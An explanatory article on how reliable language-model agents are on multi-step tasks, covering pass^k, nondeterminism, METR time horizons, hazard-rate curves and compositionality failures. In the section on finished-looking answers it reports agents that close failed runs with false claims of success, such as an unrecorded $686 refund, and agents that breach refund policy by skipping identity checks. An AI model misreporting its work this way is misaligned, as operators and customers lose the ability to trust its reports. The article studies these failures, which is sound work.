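# How reliable language models are on multi-step tasks, and when their work must be validated before use

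## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable on a multi-step task?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service desks run on such models. People increasingly use them for tasks with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program or settling a customer's claim, and any step can go wrong. Reliability on these tasks is how consistently a system completes the whole task correctly across repeated runs, different wordings of the same request and the conditions of real use. It also includes how much damage a failure can do.

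A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a database search, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the job or stops without finishing. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools, instructions and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

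### A refund in five steps

Suppose a passenger tells an airline's customer-service agent that she can't travel on Friday and wants her money back. The agent has to read the request, find the booking, apply the airline's refund policy, compute the amount and update the record. If the ticket cost $400 and the airline keeps $50 when a passenger cancels in the week before the flight, the correct result is a $350 refund on her booking.

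This is a multi-step task because its result depends on several operations, each of which can go wrong. It is also a compositional task, because a tester can pose and score the parts separately. The tester could give the model the booking and the policy and ask only which rule applies, or give it the rule and the fare and ask only for the amount. Many multi-step tasks are harder to divide into parts like these. Calming an angry customer, for example, takes several steps, but it would be hard to score one of them on its own.

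Step accuracy is the probability that the model does one step correctly, given correct inputs. That last condition matters. Suppose the agent mistakes the ticket for a fully flexible one when it applies the policy. It then computes a refund of $400, which is the right sum for a flexible ticket, and writes $400 into the record without a slip. Four of the five steps went fine on what they had to work with, and the airline is still $50 short. (If step accuracy were 95.6% throughout, errors were independent and nothing caught them later, about 80% of refunds would come out right.)

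The mistaken $400 refund looks normal. The record is complete, and the passenger gets a confirmation and has no reason to complain. This is a silent error, meaning one that leaves the output looking finished and correct.

### Why the same prompt gives different results

An agent given the same refund request twice may handle it differently. One reason is that many systems deliberately draw each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be chosen. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through a refund dispute with made-up scores. The model looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.14 and denies the request with probability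 0.02. Halving the temperature raises the first figure to 0.87, but about one run in eight still goes another way. A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change which command is run, and therefore the data that the next step starts from.

At temperature zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token instead of choosing at random. Its output can still vary because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the program picks.

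Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes how large the effect can be. Its engineers sent a Qwen model 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two unpolished versions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats the effect as an open problem.

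Other causes lie outside the model. The booking database may have changed since the last run, a tool may time out, the harness may retrieve a different passage of the policy, or the provider may have updated the model. Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the random seed does not keep the database from changing between runs.

Variation between runs isn't bad in itself. Two runs that word the confirmation differently are equally good if both refund $350. Repeatability isn't enough either, because an agent could mistake the ticket for a flexible one every time.

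### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a model can do a task at all, for example in at least one of several runs. A pair of measures shows how far this can lie from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

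pass^k = pᵏ

Suppose the agent gets the refund right 80% of the time, and consider five independent runs. The probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so pass@5, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 99.97%. The probability that all five succeed, pass^5, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both figures are accurate, so the same agent can look reliable or unreliable depending on which one is reported.

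Which measure matters depends on whether there is a way to identify a correct run. Programmers often have automatic tests for this, so one working program in five may be enough. An airline that ran the refund five times would have five proposed amounts and, without some further check, no way to tell which was right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like this. The benchmark simulates airline and retail service tasks and scores them mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. In June 2024 GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

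The formulas above describe one task with a fixed success rate, but benchmarks average over many tasks, whose success rates can differ. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each τ-bench retail task and found an average success rate of 79%. If every task had that same rate, pass@4 would have been 99.8% and pass^4 39%. The measured figures were 92% and 58%. GPT-5 got 58% of the tasks right every time, got 8% wrong every time, and had mixed results on the other 34%. This pattern is better for an airline than randomly scattered failures, because a tester has some hope of finding the kinds of request that go wrong and sending them to a person.

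Estimates of pass^k from a handful of runs can be far off. Yao and colleagues estimate it as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For c successes in n runs, this is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this formula to an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, gets a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That figure is too low, because an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy eight users in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is right on average over many such experiments, but it varies widely with only ten runs of a single task. One more success would have raised it from 2% to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%.

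So far, language models have become only somewhat more reliable as they have become more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used two benchmarks with one harness each, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may differ in size on other work.

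### What a finished-looking answer leaves open

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the two differ in 9,876 recorded runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani gives the example of an airline agent that reports a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a claim of success. Because most runs succeeded, these false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and see its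 state, only 3% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. Advani classified the closing messages by text patterns, which is a crude method, but human labels matched the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Conversely, an agent can leave the database in the correct state but break the policy along the way, which is harder to spot. For example, it might refund $350 to the right passenger without checking who was writing. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a passing score on τ-bench might be necessary but not sufficient for success. Cao and colleagues reviewed three models' successes and found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task.

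Those percentages deserve some caution, because GPT-5 did most of the judging and the breaches vary widely in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that in 128 of 140 runs, a Claude model committed the breach of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Few airlines would worry about that, but failing to check a customer's identity is more serious. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for.

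### Two meanings of "validation before use"

Validating AI work before use can mean two things. An output check tests one particular output before anyone uses it. For example, before the $350 goes into the record, a program compares the amount with the fare, or a clerk reads the case and approves it. System validation means gathering evidence, before a system is used, that it is fit for a stated purpose and conditions. For example, the airline runs the agent several times on each of several hundred past requests, then decides whether the results justify using it for this class of ticket.

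Rabanser and colleagues say that a moderately reliable agent can still be useful where a person reviews each result before it takes effect, as with many coding assistants, because the reviewer can catch mistakes. They want more evidence of reliability beforehand where the agent's output is the final action. An organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase, much as regulators certify aircraft before they enter service.

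Validating an agent and checking its outputs cannot replace each other. An agent that got 99% of refunds right in validation will still get about one in a hundred wrong, and you can't tell from the validation which one. An output check examines each refund, but it catches only the errors it tests for. A rule that no refund may exceed the fare, for example, would not have caught the mistaken $400 refund.

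They also differ in timing. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking an action and its details before the agent carries it out, especially when it involves money or customer records. A check that runs after a payment is sent can only start an attempt to recover the money. System validation happens much earlier. Its evidence covers the model, harness, policy and data that the testers used, so a change in any of these can invalidate it.

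### Longer tasks, with fewer people watching

Agents now take on jobs far longer than a refund. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026: it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The March figure is already old. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that progress was still fast and increasingly difficult to measure. A 12-hour figure is easy to misread, because the agent still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

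Language models do much of this work without anyone watching. The news site The Decoder reported Anthropic's figures on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works without human intervention. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By November 2026, developers were building agents to run for much longer. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and choose when to act across many sessions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an engineering article from the same month, covers how to keep agents running through crashes and outages on tasks that last days or weeks. It includes a section headed "Durable is not the same as correct". An agent that has misread a fare rule and saved the mistake will still have it after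 recovering perfectly from a crash.

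## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

The refund agent's success rate of about 80% over five steps is its step accuracy, 95.6%, raised to the fifth power. If every step has the same step accuracy p, errors are independent and a single error spoils the result, then the chance of getting through n steps is

success = pⁿ

At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Taking logarithms gives the inverse, which is the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to some level s:

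n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task (s = 0.5), while an agent with p = 0.999 has the same chance at 693 steps. A tester who watched a few dozen single steps could hardly tell the two agents apart, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long. If the more accurate agent must finish 99% of its tasks, those tasks can be only about ten steps long. To meet that standard on 100-step tasks, it could make an error only about once in 10,000 steps.

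### Recovering from errors

The formula assumes that nobody repairs an error, which is too gloomy for many agents. A coding agent that misspells a function name gets an error message and can fix the name. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the effective step error is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent has 99% step accuracy and repairs none of its errors, its chance of success falls to 50% at 69 steps. If it repairs half its errors, that point moves to 138 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the point moves to 693 steps, the same as for an agent with 99.9% step accuracy and no repairs. Catching and repairing more errors can therefore improve success on long tasks as much as using a better model.

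Silent errors limit how high r can go. The agent that mistook the $400 ticket for a flexible one got no error message, so nothing prompted it to correct the mistake. An agent that rechecks its work can also change correct steps into wrong ones. If it does this to a share f of its correct steps, the effective error rate rises by p × f. With p = 0.99, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the error rate per step is 1.09%, slightly worse than the 1% it would be without rechecking.

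### When errors are not independent

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, tested it with tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, or adding two long numbers. They gave these to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and other models of 2025, with no tools. If each operation had failed independently, accuracy would have declined smoothly, as pⁿ does. Instead it stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 operations. The curve that fitted was

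success = exp(−β₀ · αⁿ⁻¹ · n)

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added operation. When α is 1, this reduces to pⁿ.

With made-up values of β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, the success rate at 20 operations is 98.8%. A tester who used pⁿ to extrapolate from that result would expect about 95% at 80 operations, but the true figure would be practically zero. These tasks are artificial, and a model that could run code would do them in a few lines, but they are still a good reason not to judge long jobs by extrapolating from short ones. Hou and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in success to interference among the tokens that the model has already written.

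### METR's time horizon

In real work, the number of steps, n, is hard to determine. Fixing a bug could be one step or two hundred, depending on what counts as a step. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

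METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, a program scores them, and METR fits a logistic curve:

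ln(success / (1 − success)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, t is the time the task takes a human, a reflects the agent's overall strength, and b is how much the left-hand side falls each time t doubles. At even odds the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1 and the left-hand side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (a − 1.39)/b.

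METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that month that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

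By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 revision was partly an answer to this problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, close to METR's own 131 days. The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,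 its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fast progress on coding, where a program can check the answer, is therefore a poor guide to progress on work that is harder to check.

### How far to trust the figures

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. By contrast, METR (2026) suggested in a March note on its modelling assumptions that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut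 the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

People also misread what the horizon measures. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the main authors of the original work, stressed that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human yardstick is also a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee who already knew the code might need much less time. And a pile of small jobs doesn't add up to one long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. (If all 1,000 answers have to be right, pⁿ applies to the pile, and 99.9% accuracy on each gives only a 37% chance of a clean set.)

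Company work may be harder than METR's tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from a general index of AI capabilities, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Even a gap a quarter as large would matter to a firm planning around the published horizons.

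### From even odds to 99%

An airline can't use an agent that gets half its refunds wrong. It wants to know how long a task can be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time. To estimate that length from the 50% horizon, it needs to know how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape for this decline. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It is the rate at which an attempt fails at a given point, given that it has not failed before. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. This is pⁿ again, with minutes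 in place of steps, and it follows if a task is a long chain of subtasks that must all succeed.

If the hazard is constant, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord checked the 80% prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study. Its horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which was within the margin of error of the predicted third.

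Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in January with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall. If h is the 50% horizon, its formula can be written as

success = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter k equals 1 and rises with time when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. It falls when k is below 1, so an attempt becomes less likely to fail the longer it survives. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for METR's human testers, whose value was about 0.37. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He put the typical value for agents at about 0.6.

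The difference is small in the middle of the curve and huge at the ends. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Rearranging the Weibull formula gives the longest task it can do at success rate s:

t = h · (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

For s = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. With k = 0.6, the ratio is raised to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086 and a horizon of about 30 seconds. The table lists other points on the curves, including one for a person with the same 10-hour horizon.

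| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human testers (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 28 min |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 min | 31 s | 0.4 s |

A falling hazard helps on very long tasks but hurts when a short task must succeed almost every time. The estimate of 0.4 seconds for a person is absurd, which shows that the formula can be extrapolated only so far. The agent's 31 seconds is also uncertain, because Hamilton's text gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for k in the strongest models, and at k = 0.9 the agent's 99% horizon would be over 5 minutes.

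### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The choice of curve is also unsettled. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of time. When Hamilton compared it with the Weibull, each fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. But according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. In the 10-hour example, it would be 30 seconds under the Weibull and about 10 minutes under the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he regards 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, as deeply uncertain.

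Other data haven't settled the matter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's curve on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in a similar order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down.

Extending any smooth curve down to short tasks has a further problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all, so a 20-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 3-minute one. In the 10-hour example, the constant-hazard and log-logistic answers of 9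 and 10 minutes both fall in that interval, where a task's length is a weak predictor of whether an agent will complete it.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on faulty tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent will score 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another.

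This uncertainty also affects forecasts. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, or about ten doublings after it under a Weibull model with k = 0.6. At one doubling every 131 days, the delay is a little over two years under a constant hazard and more than three and a half years under the Weibull model.

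### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The falling hazard may not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR's data record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when in the run the agent went wrong. Hamilton inferred the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

Average success can fall more slowly on longer tasks even if the hazard stays constant throughout each task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 74%. If every task had the same constant hazard, success would drop to 55% at two hours, 30% at four and 9% at eight. The mixed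 set's averages are instead 61%, 50% and 44%. By eight hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every success comes from an easy task, where the hazard is low. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. Its results varied on the remaining third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if success depended only on a task's length and independent luck.

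Researchers disagree about how much the mixing distorts the published horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that allowing for harder tasks of the same length would cut 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. In its March note, METR expects noise in the human times to make the published 80% horizons too short. It is therefore unclear whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short overall.

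Mixing may also explain part of the gap between agents and people. METR's human curve combines testers of different ability, and the strong ones account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer, which flattens the curve and lowers k. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that METR has played down the human results because its testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. Even so, the testers were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. Hamilton may be right that people are better at correcting their errors, but the data don't establish it.

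The reason the hazard falls affects how much to trust an agent partway through a task. If the hazard falls during each run, an agent that has worked for three hours without trouble deserves more trust than one that has just started. If it falls only because the data mix easy and hard tasks, those three hours are reassuring only because they suggest that the task is an easy one. Running the task again, or taking a vote among several runs, could help with the third of tasks on which GPT-5's results varied, but not with the third that it failed every time.

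## Why do models fail at combinations of steps they can do separately?

Models are often less accurate at a step inside a long task than at the same step alone, and the formula pⁿ doesn't account for this. A refund agent might pick the right fare rule 99 times in 100 when a tester asks about nothing else, but less often when it also has to find the booking and compute the amount. A tester who multiplies the separate scores will then overestimate how many refunds are correct.

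### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. They tested models on two-part factual questions, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" A model may know that George Orwell wrote the book and when he was born, yet get the combined question wrong. The gap is the share of questions for which a model gets both parts right separately, minus the share for which it gets the combined question right.

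The gap has almost closed on questions like these. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models miss them mostly because they don't know one of the facts. But it found a wide gap when the two steps needed different kinds of reasoning. One of its questions lists the tools in a garage: one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. The model must work out how many electrical items have to go in a weatherproof cabinet. It needs common sense to pick out the electrical items and arithmetic to add one, three and one.

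Across 61 models, median accuracy was above 85% on each step. Models typically got both steps right separately on nearly 75% of the questions, but got only 42% of the combined questions right. The average drop was nearly 30 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90% to 73%, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model from 90% to 60%. People without special expertise did about equally well on the combined questions and the separate steps.

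Accumulated error can't explain a drop of this size, because the 75% already excludes every question on which a model got either step wrong. Some of the gap may come from skipped steps, since in the combined question the model isn't told to identify the electrical items, as it is in the separate version, and has to notice that it must sort them. Alazraki and colleagues also found that such mixed questions are rare in training data, and that models working on them mainly activated the neurons they use for maths. The main results cover open models of up to 141 billion parameters, and each model answered each question once.

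In May 2026, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues tested 15 models on much longer chains (*When LLMs Stop Following Steps*). The chains were written-out arithmetic procedures in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

The success rate falls steeply, but much less steeply than pⁿ predicts. By that formula, if 63% of five-step procedures succeed, a 95-step procedure should succeed about once in 6,500 attempts. The averages combine strong models with weak ones, and easy additions with chains of multiplications that produce results of up to 190 digits. This mix of easy and hard cases flattens the curve, as it does in METR's data.

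A more direct way to test the effect of combining steps is to vary how far back their inputs come from. Accuracy fell by almost 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the latest ones. Even this drop may overstate the effect, because only the procedures limited to the latest results include sets that repeat a single operation, and models scored 22 points higher on those sets than on mixed operations.

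Many of the failures were unreadable answers or unfinished working rather than wrong sums. As tasks grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, and models more often stopped their written working before the last step. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models and gave the models no tools.

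### Matching memorised patterns

An early explanation was that models don't learn general procedures. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model solves a multi-step problem by matching pieces of it to computations in its training data. If so, the model would do well on familiar combinations of steps and badly on new ones, even if each step was simple.

When Dziri and colleagues tested them, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. They also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, and training it on the written-out working didn't help. It also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right without doing the whole multiplication. On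 one type of problem, 82% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

Dziri and colleagues' most direct evidence was a count of how often each piece of a computation occurred in the training data. Pieces of the problems that GPT-3 solved were much more common there than pieces of the problems it missed. But this is a correlation, and they had no access to the models' internal activity to check what caused the answers. They also proved that success decays exponentially as a problem grows, but the proof rests on much the same assumptions as pⁿ, so it would apply equally to a person who makes occasional mistakes when working by hand.

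The strong form of this explanation, that models have no general procedures to follow, is hard to defend for later models. By 2025, GPT-5 could keep a running total through more than 2,000 additions. The numbers were newly generated, so it can't have memorised the results.

### Interference inside the model

Another explanation is that a model has the right procedure but makes small errors in carrying it out. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token when predicting the next. When a model adds two long numbers, each step needs only two digits and a carry. Attention should give the other digits no weight, but in practice it gives some of them a little.

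Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, turned this idea into a formula with two parameters. They suppose that the model's internal result differs from the ideal one by an error with q components. Each component is a random draw from a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model picks a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

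success = P(χ²_q < q / (r · c²))

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q standard normal draws, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

success = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

With a made-up noise rate of r = 0.0001, the predicted success rate is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Hou and colleagues found a curve of this shape in 2025, and they too suspected interference among tokens.

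Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list and adding binary numbers, with 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula fitted again.

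Raju and Netrapalli also tried a remedy that follows from the theory. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place and made it easier to pick out. With this prompt, the smaller Flash model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This result is better evidence for the theory than a well-fitting curve, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit for the wrong reasons. A version in which the spread grows only with the square root of the length fits about as well, but they preferred theirs because its values of q are easier to interpret. They inferred the attention errors from the answers and did not measure them inside the models.

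A model internally represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Because it stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, some directions overlap. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for the two halves of factual questions like the one about *1984*, using only questions whose halves the model could answer separately. The greater the overlap, the more often the model got the combined question wrong, so they could predict which combinations were likely to fail without asking the combined questions. They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and have not yet extended the method to reasoning models.

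In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked over a hundred model variants to count repeated letters. Each model was almost exact up to some limit, then abruptly began to give wildly wrong answers, often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. In Gemma 3 27B, an internal signal that had tracked the count broke down at the same point. GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it also had to solve a reasoning or coding problem than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length. This suggests that counting and problem-solving draw on the same limited resource, which would help to explain why a step gets harder when combined with others.

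### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent rereads its own earlier output at every step, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether those mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

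To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model added correctly to the total it already had, so inheriting a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. They call this self-conditioning, and argue that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

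Longer histories also lowered accuracy somewhat, but mostly in smaller models. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But they were just as prone to self-conditioning as the smaller models.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first error. If a single error fails the whole task, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate either, because the run has already failed when the effect begins. It matters when the agent could still recover, or when later steps are useful on their own. For example, an agent that misreads one fare rule in the morning might also handle the afternoon's claims worse if the earlier cases stay in its context.

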